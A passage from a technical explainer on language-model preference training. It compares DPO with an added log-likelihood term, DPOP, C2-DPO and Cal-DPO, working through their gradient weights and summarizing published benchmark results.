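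The averaged variant uses a coefficient of 0.2, apparently with a beta of 0.5. Although 0.2 is much larger than 0.005, on a 200-token response the term starts with only 0.4% of the DPO part's weight, less than half the relative weight in the main experiments. The two parts become equal only at a margin of about 6.2.

For a 200-token response, the term's weights relative to DPO's initial push are 0.004, 0.01, 0.1 and 20, a 5,000-fold range. The reported effects on likelihood fit these weights reasonably well. At 0.01, the term reduced the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses, and at around 0.1, Pang and colleagues saw that likelihood rise. The models, data and response lengths differ too much to show how the effect changes with weight, but these results make 0.01 to 0.1 a more sensible range to start a search than the 20 implied by the loss as Cho and colleagues write it.

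To target a relative weight of $\rho$ at the start of training, one can set $\alpha = \rho L\beta/2$ for an averaged term and $\alpha = \rho\beta/2$ for a summed one. With a target of 10% and $\beta = 0.1$, alpha is 1 for 200-token responses and 5 for 1,000-token responses if the term is averaged, or 0.005 for both if it is summed. The supervised term adds almost no training time per run. Cho and colleagues report 6 hours and 12 minutes for a run with it and 6 hours and 10 minutes without, so the added time comes from the number of runs needed to tune alpha.

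### Released models and software

Developers have used the combined loss well beyond small experiments. Cho and colleagues cite the 2024 technical report on NVIDIA's large Nemotron-4 340B model as one source of the loss.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation describes Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a recipe for training vision-language models, which take images as well as text. MPO adds three losses: DPO with a weight of 0.8, a binary classifier that learns to label chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0, with a weight of 0.2, and the supervised loss with a weight of 1.0. Whether the supervised loss dominates depends on whether the code sums or averages it over tokens. If the classifier uses the implicit reward as its score, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the two preference losses together raise the chosen response's log-likelihood with a weight of about 0.05 at the start of training.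 The supervised loss adds 1 to that weight if the code sums, and 0.005 on a 200-token response if it averages.

TRL now lets developers build such mixtures from a list. The loss type "sigmoid" is the standard DPO loss and the default, "sft" is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, and a second list sets their weights. DPO with a supervised term of weight 1 looks like this:

```
DPOConfig(
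    beta=0.1,
    loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"],
    loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0],
)
```

Hugging Face describes "sft" as the negative log-likelihood loss, which could mean either a sum or an average over tokens, so it's worth checking which one the installed version uses before copying an alpha from a paper into the second list. The mixture also can't be used with TRL's Liger Kernel integration, which accepts only one loss type at a time. Liger Kernel is a set of optimized routines that Hugging Face credits with a 60% cut in memory use.

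The abbreviation RPO is confusing because it refers to more than one loss. Pang and colleagues' Iterative RPO (reasoning preference optimization) and Liu and colleagues' RPO (regularized preference optimization) use almost the same formula, but the first averages the log-likelihood over tokens, while the second, in its main form, sums it. An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also described a loss of this kind under the name RPO.

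TRL logs the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during training, which makes displacement easy to spot. It also logs the average margin, but using that average in the formula for $\rho$ can considerably overstate the supervised term's share, because the pairs that the model still gets wrong supply most of DPO's gradient. If half the pairs have a margin of 0 and the other half a margin of 6, the average margin is 3, which gives $\sigma(-m) = 0.047$. The true average of $\sigma(-m)$ over the pairs is 0.25, about five times as large.

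## Does adding the log-likelihood term produce better models?

Making the chosen responses more likely doesn't guarantee that a model gives better answers. The largest reported gain in answer quality from the log-likelihood term is on reasoning problems, where Pang and colleagues' model scored about 11 percentage points higher on grade-school math than it did with plain DPO. On general chat, the reported gains are small enough that chance could account for most of them, and some later experiments showed no gain or a loss.

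### Reasoning problems

Pang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Solutions with the correct final answer became candidates for the chosen response and the rest for the rejected one, regardless of their reasoning. They followed nearly the same procedure for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives test accuracy in percent, using the harder Challenge questions for ARC.

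| Training | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the NLL term, three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, adding the term raises the score by 11.3 points when training starts from the original chat model. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of this difference is about 1.8 points, and the choice of test problems can't explain the gain. The 5.3-point gain over DPO on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, is also well beyond sampling error. On ARC, the run with the term and the better of the two runs without it differ by 1.3 points, or about 15 of 1,172 questions, which could easily be noise.

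These error estimates don't include variation between training runs, since the paper gives a single figure for each method. Pang and colleagues also tuned alpha for the combined loss but don't describe separate tuning for the plain DPO baseline, so the comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the log-likelihood term.

The paper's best GSM8K result is 88.7%, from a majority vote over 32 sampled answers after four rounds of training. In each round, the current model writes the solutions used to train the next one. With a single answer per problem, as in the table, the final model scored 81.6%, 26 points above the starting model. Plain DPO accounts for 6.2 of those points, adding the term in the first round accounts for another 11.3, and the three further rounds account for the remaining 8.5. More data explains only part of the benefit of further rounds, because a single round on twice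 as many pairs reached 74.8%, while two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%. All the multi-round runs used the combined loss, so we can't tell how much of the later gain depends on the term.

### Where the reasoning gain comes from

Subtracting the starting model's accuracy from the other scores gives a surprisingly simple pattern.

| Gain in percentage points | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training alone | 9.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
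| DPO alone | 6.2 | 5.0 | -0.1 |
| Sum of the two | 15.8 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 17.5 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The gain from the combined loss is about the sum of the gains from supervised training alone and DPO alone. Three tasks with one model are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that the log-likelihood term helps largely because imitating the chosen solutions is useful in itself. On MATH, supervised training alone scores within 0.9 points of the combined loss, a difference of little more than one standard error. The term made a large difference to DPO on that task, but the comparison with rejected solutions may have added very little to supervised training.

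Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO works much less well than combining them. DPO lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH, although it raised accuracy on ARC. With the log-likelihood term in the loss, the fine-tuned model reached 73.1% on GSM8K, the same as without prior fine-tuning. So the term also seems to stop DPO from undoing the gains from supervised training.

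The likelihood curves only partly support crediting all of these gains to the prevention of likelihood displacement. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely on GSM8K, yet accuracy rose by 6.2 points. On ARC and MATH, their likelihood barely increased, and accuracy rose by 5 points on ARC but did not improve on MATH. Whether the chosen solutions become more or less likely is therefore a poor guide to whether plain DPO improves the model. With the log-likelihood term, the chosen solutions became clearly more likely on all three tasks and accuracy was higher than with plain DPO, but the extra supervised training could have caused both.

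Pang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the log-likelihood term is necessary when the responses come from other models. In their data, the model itself wrote most of the solutions, so both responses in a pair had a reasonably high probability from the start.

### Small differences on chat

Liu and colleagues tested the term on that other kind of data, though for general chat. They used two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Google's Gemma. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various language models, and the Gemma model on a smaller mixture of public preference datasets. They ran DPO on each model with and without the supervised term, keeping the other settings the same.

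| Measure | Mistral, with term | Mistral, without | Gemma, with term | Gemma, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, % | 21.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| The same, length-controlled, % | 23.3 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 15.4 |

GPT-4 judges the answers in both benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, so 160 scored answers, and the Mistral model's gain of 0.10 amounts to one extra point on about 16 of them. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The Gemma model's gain in the uncorrected win rate is equivalent to winning on about one more prompt. The Mistral model's gain is 3.7 percentage points before the length correction and 2.1 after it, so some of the gain probably came from longer answers.

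Liu and colleagues also compared the models directly on held-out prompts from their training datasets. GPT-4 judged the answers to 200 prompts, and discarding unusable verdicts left 150 examples for each model. The version with the term won 56% of the comparisons for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With 150 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so neither result rules out an even split. Discarding a quarter of the verdicts adds some doubt.

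All of these differences favour the term, which is mild evidence for a real effect. But the measures are not independent, because each model's scores come from the same pair of trained models, and the listed settings include only one random seed. The official Zephyr model in the Mistral series, also trained with DPO, has a length-controlled win rate of 13.2%. This is 8 points below Liu and colleagues' plain DPO model, a gap nearly four times the difference the term made. Differences in training settings probably explain much of this gap, which shows how sensitive the benchmark is to choices unrelated to the term.

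The paper's appendix has math, reasoning and coding results for the Gemma model, using different training software and the token-averaged version of the term. Accuracy on GSM8K was 49.9% with the term and 45.3% without it. On the easier ARC questions, accuracy was 79.1% with the term and 75.7% without it, and on the harder ones it was 49.8% with the term and 50.0% without it. Both models scored 54.2% on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. On a stricter version of those tasks, the model with the term scored 46.3% and the one without it 43.9%. The coding percentages are consistent with a test of 378 problems, which would make the last gap nine problems.

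The GSM8K difference is the strongest of these, at a little over two standard errors. It is somewhat hard to explain, because the averaged term was so weak relative to DPO at the start of training. The term could still have mattered later, but ordinary variation between runs could also account for a good part of the gain. We would learn much more from a second pair of runs with another seed than from another benchmark on the same two models.

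Relative to DPO, the log-likelihood term was about a tenth as strong in the main chat experiments as in the math experiments of Pang and colleagues. The smaller gain on chat therefore doesn't by itself show that the term matters less for chat than for reasoning.

### Better scores while chosen responses become less likely

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the term on chat, using responses the model wrote itself. In each round, the current model invented instructions and answered each one several times, and a separate reward model, PairRM, picked the best and worst answers as the preference pair. They compared training losses on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

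Pairs of this kind differ considerably from those in UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model assigned its own responses average log-probabilities of -107.8 (chosen) and -110.4 (rejected), compared with -361.5 and -461.1 for UltraFeedback's. The model's own responses were also much more similar to each other. This similarity makes the pairs harder to rank correctly, and they suspect that forcing the model to separate them contributes to the increasingly long answers that iterative DPO produced.

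Their remedy changes the comparison before adding any supervised term. Let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both under the reference model. The modified loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m - \kappa\beta s_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the usual margin and $\kappa$ is a small positive number, which the paper calls alpha. If the reference model already favours the chosen response, training demands a larger margin. If it favours the rejected one, training demands less. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, a difference of 100 in the reference log-probabilities shifts the demand by 0.5. Since shorter responses tend to have higher log-probabilities, the change also gives more weight to pairs in which the chosen response is the shorter one, and it reduced the growth in answer length.

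Under this loss, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training, but benchmark scores improved. Shen and colleagues took the fall as a sign that the model's output distribution was shifting, which may well be necessary for the model to improve. They added the token-averaged log-likelihood term because a rapid shift could make training unstable, not because the falling likelihoods had visibly harmed the answers.

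The effect of the log-likelihood term depended on which comparison loss it was added to. It had "only a marginal effect on performance" when added to plain DPO. With the modified loss, it largely halted the decline in the implicit rewards and gave clearly better scores among models whose answers were equally long. Shen and colleagues present these comparisons as curves without error estimates, and they picked the best of several settings for each method, so the size of the term's effect with the modified loss is uncertain.

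The weak result with plain DPO comes from a fairer test of the term than many null results do, because the search covered alphas of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. But the term was not strong at any of these values. The measured log-probabilities imply responses of roughly 400 tokens, and at that length the term's push is only 1% to 3% as large as DPO's initial push. It is 10% as large with the setting that Pang and colleagues used, on a 200-token solution.

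### Stronger models and fresher responses

Later experiments have not reproduced the large gain on reasoning. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) used iterative DPO to train models that solve math problems over several turns, starting from supervised fine-tuned checkpoints. Adding the term made performance worse, and the best model trained with it came from the second round. The paper suggests that the term narrows the range of responses the model produces, which gives it less to learn from in later rounds. It also reports that the term helps when the starting model substantially underfits its fine-tuning data, meaning that further supervised training would still improve it.

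That condition fits the gains in Pang and colleagues' experiments fairly well. Their Llama 2 chat model had plenty to learn from correct solutions, since supervised training alone improved its GSM8K score by 9.6 points. But underfitting can't fully explain the gains, because the term added 12.8 points over plain DPO even after supervised training on those same solutions.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested the term with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer and much smaller model. In online DPO, the model being trained writes new responses throughout training. In the semi-online version, a copy of the model writes the responses and is updated only at intervals. With a weight of 1, the term improved neither the reward on held-out prompts nor the entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is.

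Fresh responses are one plausible reason for this. If probability shifts from the chosen response to a bad response outside the data, the model will soon generate that bad response, which can then become the rejected response in a new pair. Plain DPO on a fixed dataset lacks this correction. Pang and colleagues train in rounds and get the correction only between them, and their largest measured gain from the log-likelihood term came within the first round.

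The likelihood problem still appears in newer work. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that in the later stages of DPO on reasoning data, the chosen response's reward stopped growing steadily while the rejected response's reward dropped sharply. *ChainPrune* (2026), which aims to remove redundant steps from long chains of reasoning, justifies the combined loss by arguing that it relaxes the condition for the chosen response to become more likely. This argument is sound for likelihood, but the results above show that making the chosen response more likely does not necessarily improve accuracy.

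The benefit of adding the log-likelihood term may depend largely on whether the chosen responses are still worth imitating. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Supervised training on them lowered the scores on every evaluation, probably because the starting model had already learned from better data. But DPO on pairs of the same responses and much weaker ones, from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave strong gains in math and code.

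If the gains from imitation and comparison add up as they did for Llama 2, a heavily weighted log-likelihood term would have reduced the benefit of DPO in that case. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone is therefore a useful test before adding the term. If the scores rise, the term has a good chance of helping. If they don't, a small weight may still be worth trying, because in the GSM8K experiments plain DPO also destroyed some of what the model had already learned.

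## What does a penalty for falling below the reference model do?

The NLL term keeps raising the chosen response's likelihood even when nothing has lowered it, which is a drawback if that response isn't worth imitating. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds support only when the chosen response has become less likely than it is under the reference model. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced it in *Smaug* (2024). (Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses the same acronym for a different method, which penalizes the reference model's own most likely response.)

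With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-r_w)\big)$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the usual margin. The third is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, so the loss is then plain DPO. Below that level, the maximum equals $-r_w$, and the whole bracket, $z$, becomes

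$$z = (1+\lambda)\,r_w - r_l$$

The gradient follows directly, with $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities as before:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[(1+\lambda)\,g_w - g_l\big]$$

When the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, DPOP multiplies DPO's upward push on that response by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, this push is six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected response. The penalty uses only log-probabilities that DPO already computes, and Cho and colleagues measured almost the same training time for both losses. They had to write their own implementation of DPOP because TRL did not include one.

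### A soft floor

Model A from the first section has log-ratios of -10 for the chosen response and -60 for the rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit rewards are -1 and -6, and its margin is 5. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty subtracts 5 from the margin, so $z$ falls to 0 and the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.69, its value at the start of training.

But Model A can also reduce the loss without making the chosen response any more likely. If the rejected log-ratio falls from -60 to -110, $z$ is 5 again and the loss is back to 0.007. The penalty therefore makes a fall in the chosen response's probability harder to offset, but does not prevent it. In plain DPO, a fall of 1 in the rejected log-ratio offsets a fall of 1 in the chosen one. With the penalty, the rejected log-ratio has to fall by $1+\lambda$ instead when the chosen log-ratio is below 0. At $\lambda = 50$, it would have to reach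 -560 to bring $z$ back to 5.

The table compares the upward push on the chosen response under three losses, all with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPOP loss, lambda 5 | Push, plain DPO | Push, NLL term with alpha 0.05 | Push, DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (-10, -60) | 0.69 | 0.0007 | 0.051 | 0.3 |
| Model A after a further fall (-10, -110) | 0.007 | 0.000005 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
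| Model B (+10, -40) | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.051 | 0.0007 |

For Model A, the penalty makes the upward push on the chosen response about 450 times as strong as in plain DPO. It also makes the downward push on the rejected response about 75 times as strong, because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, where it lowers $z$ and so raises $\sigma(-z)$, which scales both pushes. A penalty added outside the sigmoid would push the chosen response up without strengthening the downward push on the rejected one.

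### What happens near the floor

The fixed-gradient example from the section on the NLL term shows what training would do around the reference level. In that example, plain DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by 1 and the rejected one by 4 per step, in units of the step size. Just below the reference level, with $\lambda = 5$, the chosen log-probability changes by $0.05 \times (600 - 120) = +24$ and the rejected one by $0.05 \times (720 - 200) = +26$, so the corrective step raises the rejected response slightly more than the chosen one.

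The chosen response soon returns to the floor, though, and plain DPO resumes. If the steps are small and the gradients stay the same, about one step in 25 is corrective. The chosen response then stays close to its reference probability while the rejected one falls by an average of 2.8 per step. This rate is the same for any lambda above 0.2, the smallest value at which the corrective step raises the chosen response. A larger lambda only makes the corrections rarer and more abrupt.

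If plain DPO would lower the likelihood of a pair's chosen response, the penalty by itself tends to keep that likelihood at its starting value rather than raise it. The penalty has no effect on pairs where plain DPO already raises the chosen response's likelihood.

### Differences from the log-likelihood term

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, describe DPOP as supervised training that switches on only when the chosen response falls below the reference level. This describes the direction of the extra push well, since it is $g_w$ in both cases, but the strength of DPOP's push depends on $z$. The penalty acts like an NLL term with $\alpha = \lambda\beta\sigma(-z)$, which is 0.25 for Model A and only 0.003 after the rejected response has fallen further.

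The penalty has an advantage over a fixed alpha because it fades together with the DPO part, which keeps the ratio of the upward push to the downward push at $1+\lambda$ below the floor. This ratio is also the same for every token regardless of response length, unlike with an NLL term averaged over tokens.

While the penalty is active, it adds a push on the chosen response that is lambda times as strong as DPO's own, or 5 times in this example. By comparison, Pang and colleagues' NLL term was about 0.1 times as strong as DPO's push at the start of training on a 200-token solution.

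DPOP provides no supervised training when the chosen response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. If the large gains on reasoning came mainly from imitating good solutions, as the results for Llama 2 suggest, DPOP should deliver less of that benefit. By the same reasoning, it should do less damage when the model has little left to learn from the chosen responses.

DPOP also depends on the quality of the reference model. The DPOP penalty is zero at the start of training for every chosen response, even one that the reference model would almost never write. The penalty only discourages the response's probability from falling below that starting value, whereas the NLL term would also push it higher.

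A result in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) helps explain why a floor at the reference level might still be useful. Hu, He and Wipf study losses, including DPO, that compare the two responses only through a difference between functions of their probability ratios. Suppose the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if such a loss improves the model on the poor prompts, it also moves the model away from the ideal on the good ones.

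DPOP is outside this family because its penalty depends only on the chosen response. The floor helps preserve what the model already does well on prompts where the reference model is strong, but on other prompts it preserves a poor starting point, and any improvement has to come from the DPO part of the loss. The theorem does not show that DPOP escapes this trade-off, since the penalty protects only one response per prompt, which is a small part of the model's distribution.

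### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

The penalty was introduced to handle pairs of nearly identical responses. For example, two solutions to a math problem might differ in a single digit. The tokens before that digit are the same in both solutions and have the same context, so their gradients are identical and cancel in $g_w - g_l$. Plain DPO therefore does nothing directly to keep this shared opening likely, and the opening's probability can drift as the shared parameters change.

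At the digit where the two solutions differ, DPO makes the correct token more likely and the wrong one less likely. After the digit, the words that the two solutions share can become less likely in the chosen one, as in the sentiment experiment with longer labels. When the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model, DPOP adds an upward push on the whole response. This push supports the shared opening with a weight of lambda relative to the push on the rejected response, and it strengthens the support for the words after the digit.

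According to Xie and colleagues, Pal and colleagues proved that DPO tends to make both responses less likely when the two are similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity within pairs as an important cause of displacement, and attributes that similarity to how developers generate preference datasets.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) acknowledges that Pal and colleagues showed the effect in controlled settings, but reports that in more general settings a small edit distance between the two responses does not indicate displacement, while similarity between the model's internal representations of them does. This weakens the case for Pal and colleagues' explanation more than the case for the penalty, because the penalty responds to a fall in the chosen response's likelihood whatever caused it.

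### The rejected response can still go to zero

Cho and colleagues argue that DPOP does not fix DPO's basic fault. If the chosen response's log-ratio is fixed, even at a very low value, $z$ grows without limit as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The loss therefore still approaches its minimum as long as the chosen response keeps some positive probability. In the three-response example of Liu and colleagues, the policy that writes the worst response 99% of the time has a loss of zero under DPOP too.

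This objection is correct. DPOP leaves the minimum unchanged, but it can change the path of a real run a good deal, because at $\lambda = 5$ it penalizes lowering the chosen response's likelihood six times as heavily. This is the opposite of a small alpha, which moves the minimum but barely changes the path. Real runs end long before the minimum, so we can't judge how well DPOP works from this objection alone.

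The penalty depends on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to its reference probability. The log-ratio of a long response can easily fall by 10, which subtracts 5 from the margin when beta is 0.1 and lambda is 5. This weakens a further point in the objection from Cho and colleagues, that the penalty becomes substantial only as the chosen response's probability approaches zero. Their claim is roughly true of their plotted example, where the reference probability is 0.4. With the same beta and lambda, a drop from 0.4 to 0.1 subtracts only about 0.7.

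They also note that in both DPO and DPOP, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, $\beta\sigma(-z)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, grows without limit as that probability shrinks. But training changes the probability through the model's parameters, and in the gradient with respect to those parameters, the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ becomes part of the gradient of the log-probability. The weight on that gradient is $\beta\sigma(-z)$, which never exceeds $\beta$.

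### A toy task and a language model

Cho and colleagues tested the objection on an artificial task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. They trained a small, randomly initialized neural network on one preference pair per prompt, which left two responses per prompt outside the data. Under DPO, the chosen responses became less likely. Under DPOP, their probabilities neither fell nor rose, and on one prompt the chosen response ended with almost the same probability as under the reference model. The probabilities of the rejected responses fell to zero, and on two of the prompts some of the probability went to responses outside the data.

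This result matches the prediction from the calculation with fixed gradients. The penalty stopped the fall, as intended, but did not direct the freed probability to the chosen response, whereas DPO with an NLL term did. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how good the unseen responses are. Cho and colleagues treat them as wrong, but in real data some could be better than the chosen one.

DPOP did better in their experiment with a language model, which is the demanding Qwen run described earlier, here with a lambda of 5. The chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and both changed less than with the NLL term. The table gives the KL divergence from the reference model at the end of the run.

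| Loss | KL divergence after 100 passes |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 372 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 347 |
| DPOP | 240 |
| Bounded DPO (Cho and colleagues' own method) | 177 |

The DPOP model's value of 240 is still about two thirds of plain DPO's, so Cho and colleagues' description of the model as closely aligned with the reference is true only in comparison with plain DPO. When asked to solve $x^2 + 3 = 12$, the DPOP model wrote a coherent solution instead of an endless loop, but it computed $12 - 3$ as 8 and gave 0.8 as the answer. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

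The chosen responses rose here but not in the toy task, even though the penalty alone doesn't push them above the reference level and plain DPO lowered them on average in the same setting. One likely reason is that the pairs share parameters, so a strong correction on one chosen response also raises others that resemble it. Another is the run's unusually high learning rate, which would let each correction overshoot the reference level. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but if overshooting explains most of the rise, a run with an ordinary, lower learning rate should show a smaller one.

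A floor also can't resolve conflicts between pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests such a conflict with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, which raises the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. Of 60 comparisons, 50 are between the first response and the third, so the data mostly favour raising the first. DPO ended with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which made the second response the least likely even though it has the highest reward. The policy's average reward was 0.895, compared with 1 for choosing at random.

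DPOP produced the same wrong order. Its penalty acts on the few pairs that the best response wins, so a large enough lambda might have prevented the reversal. But because the policy has only one parameter, protecting one chosen response makes another less likely, and the policy can't both represent the correct order and fully satisfy every pair. The paper's method, AuxDPO, kept the correct order.

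### Choosing lambda

Published values of lambda differ by a factor of ten. Cho and colleagues used 5, and Xie and colleagues used 50. Both attribute their choice to Pal and colleagues, who presumably used more than one value.

Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on math solutions from MetaMath, paired as Pal and colleagues describe. They made one pass of a little over 3,000 steps, with betas from 0.02 to 0.2 and learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. At the higher rate, plain DPO with betas of 0.02 and 0.04 repeated tokens so badly that Xie and colleagues reported no score. DPOP tolerated the higher rate much better and scored above DPO throughout. But at a beta of 0.02, it also repeated tokens occasionally, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

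They conclude that lambda has to suit both beta and the learning rate. The formula suggests why a lambda of 50 was not enough. When the chosen response is exactly as likely as under the reference model, DPOP's push against the rejected response weakens only as the rejected response's log-ratio falls. For $z$ to reach 5, this log-ratio must fall to -25 at a beta of 0.2, but to -250 at a beta of 0.02. Raising lambda protects the chosen response but doesn't change how far the rejected one must fall. If the damage comes from pushing the rejected response too far, as Xie and colleagues believe, a larger lambda would be the wrong correction. Their own method puts the hinge on the rejected response instead.

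### Moving, softening and localizing the penalty

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use penalties that resemble DPOP's, though most of them constrain something other than the chosen response's likelihood. *C2-DPO* (2025) moves the penalty outside the sigmoid and makes it two-sided. With $u$ and $v$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, it adds

$$\lambda\,(u + v)^2$$

to the DPO loss. The penalty is $4{,}900\lambda$ for Model A and $900\lambda$ for Model B. It does not fade as the margin grows, and when both responses have become less likely, it pulls both back up. It vanishes only when the chosen log-ratio has risen by as much as the rejected one has fallen, which for a margin of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$ means +25 and -25.

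That is a much stricter requirement than DPOP's floor. It can also be impossible to meet for short answers. A response with a reference probability of 0.4 can't have a log-ratio above 0.92, so the rejected log-ratio couldn't fall below -0.92 without a penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses data in which annotators also rate the responses. It adds hinge penalties outside the sigmoid when the difference between the two log-ratios differs too much from the difference between the ratings. The penalties improved results with Llama and Mistral models and made them worse with Zephyr-7B. They don't stop the chosen response from becoming less likely, because the penalties stay the same when both log-ratios fall by the same amount.

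The same is true of the one-sided penalty in *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which applies once the margin $m$ is positive. It reduces the pull toward a wider margin by a constant $\varepsilon$, so training on a clearly labelled pair settles where $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, a margin of about 4.6 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This finite margin removes the incentive to keep pushing the rejected response down forever, but the probabilities of both responses can still fall together.

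Other work softens the corner of the hinge. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the constraint is a minimum gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and a smooth function replaces $\max(0, x)$:

$$\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log\!\left(1+e^{\tau x}\right)$$

The smooth version is always slightly larger than the hard one and approaches it as $\tau$ grows. The same change to DPOP would make the penalty act before the chosen response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. At the reference level the smooth function has a slope of one half, so with a lambda of 5 the upward push on the chosen response would be 3.5 times the downward push on the rejected one from the first step. The chosen response's likelihood could then end up somewhat above the reference level, but training would include some imitation that plain DPOP avoids.

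DPOP also treats the response as a whole, so gains on easy tokens can offset losses on important ones. Suppose that in a 200-token solution, the log-probability of each of ten key digits falls by 1 and that of each of the other 190 tokens rises by 0.06. The total log-ratio is +1.4, so the penalty is zero even though every key digit is 63% less likely than before. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) splits log-ratios by token and adds a compensation based on the estimated risk of each token. It mainly describes this for rejected responses, where a high risk score marks text the model has become too confident about. A penalty on each chosen token that falls below its reference probability would apply to the ten digits, but it would also penalize harmless changes of wording.

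## Can implicit rewards be held at fixed absolute values?

DPOP puts a floor under the chosen response's likelihood but lets the rejected response fall without limit. A stricter anchor gives both log-ratios a value at which to settle. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared errors to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u - v) + \left(u - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(v + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

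As before, $u$ and $v$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Beta no longer appears in the preference term, only in the targets. Multiplying the targets by beta gives implicit rewards of +1/2 and -1/2.

### Closer to regression than to DPO

At $\beta = 0.1$, Cal-DPO is essentially a regression of the log-ratios toward two constants, the targets +5 and -5. At the start of training, the squared error pulls the chosen log-ratio up with a strength of 10, and the preference term pulls it up with a strength of 0.5. The preference term's pull can never exceed 1, so it is weaker than the squared error's pull whenever the chosen log-ratio is more than 0.5 away from its target. Near the targets, the preference term's pull almost vanishes because the gap between the log-ratios is about 10.

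The first step points in the same direction as plain DPO's, so it doesn't protect the chosen response. Both log-ratios start at zero and the targets are symmetric, which makes the upward and downward pushes equal. Protection begins once the log-ratios move. In the earlier example with fixed gradients, where plain DPO keeps lowering the chosen response, the chosen log-ratio would fall to about -0.1, return to zero by the time the rejected one reached -1.3, and then rise to +5.

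Cal-DPO also distinguishes Model A, whose log-ratios are -10 and -60, from Model B, whose log-ratios are +10 and -40. The squared errors sum to 3,250 for Model A and 1,250 for Model B. Both of Model A's log-ratios are below their targets, so the loss pushes both up.

### Targets that a response can't reach

Expanding the squares shows how beta changes the method:

$$\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(v + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2\beta^2} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}(u-v) + u^2 + v^2$$

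Only $u^2 + v^2$ constrains the log-ratios individually. The middle term favors a larger gap between them, as DPO does, but its gradient doesn't shrink as the gap grows. Its weight is $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.001$ the weight is 1,000 and the targets are +500 and -500.

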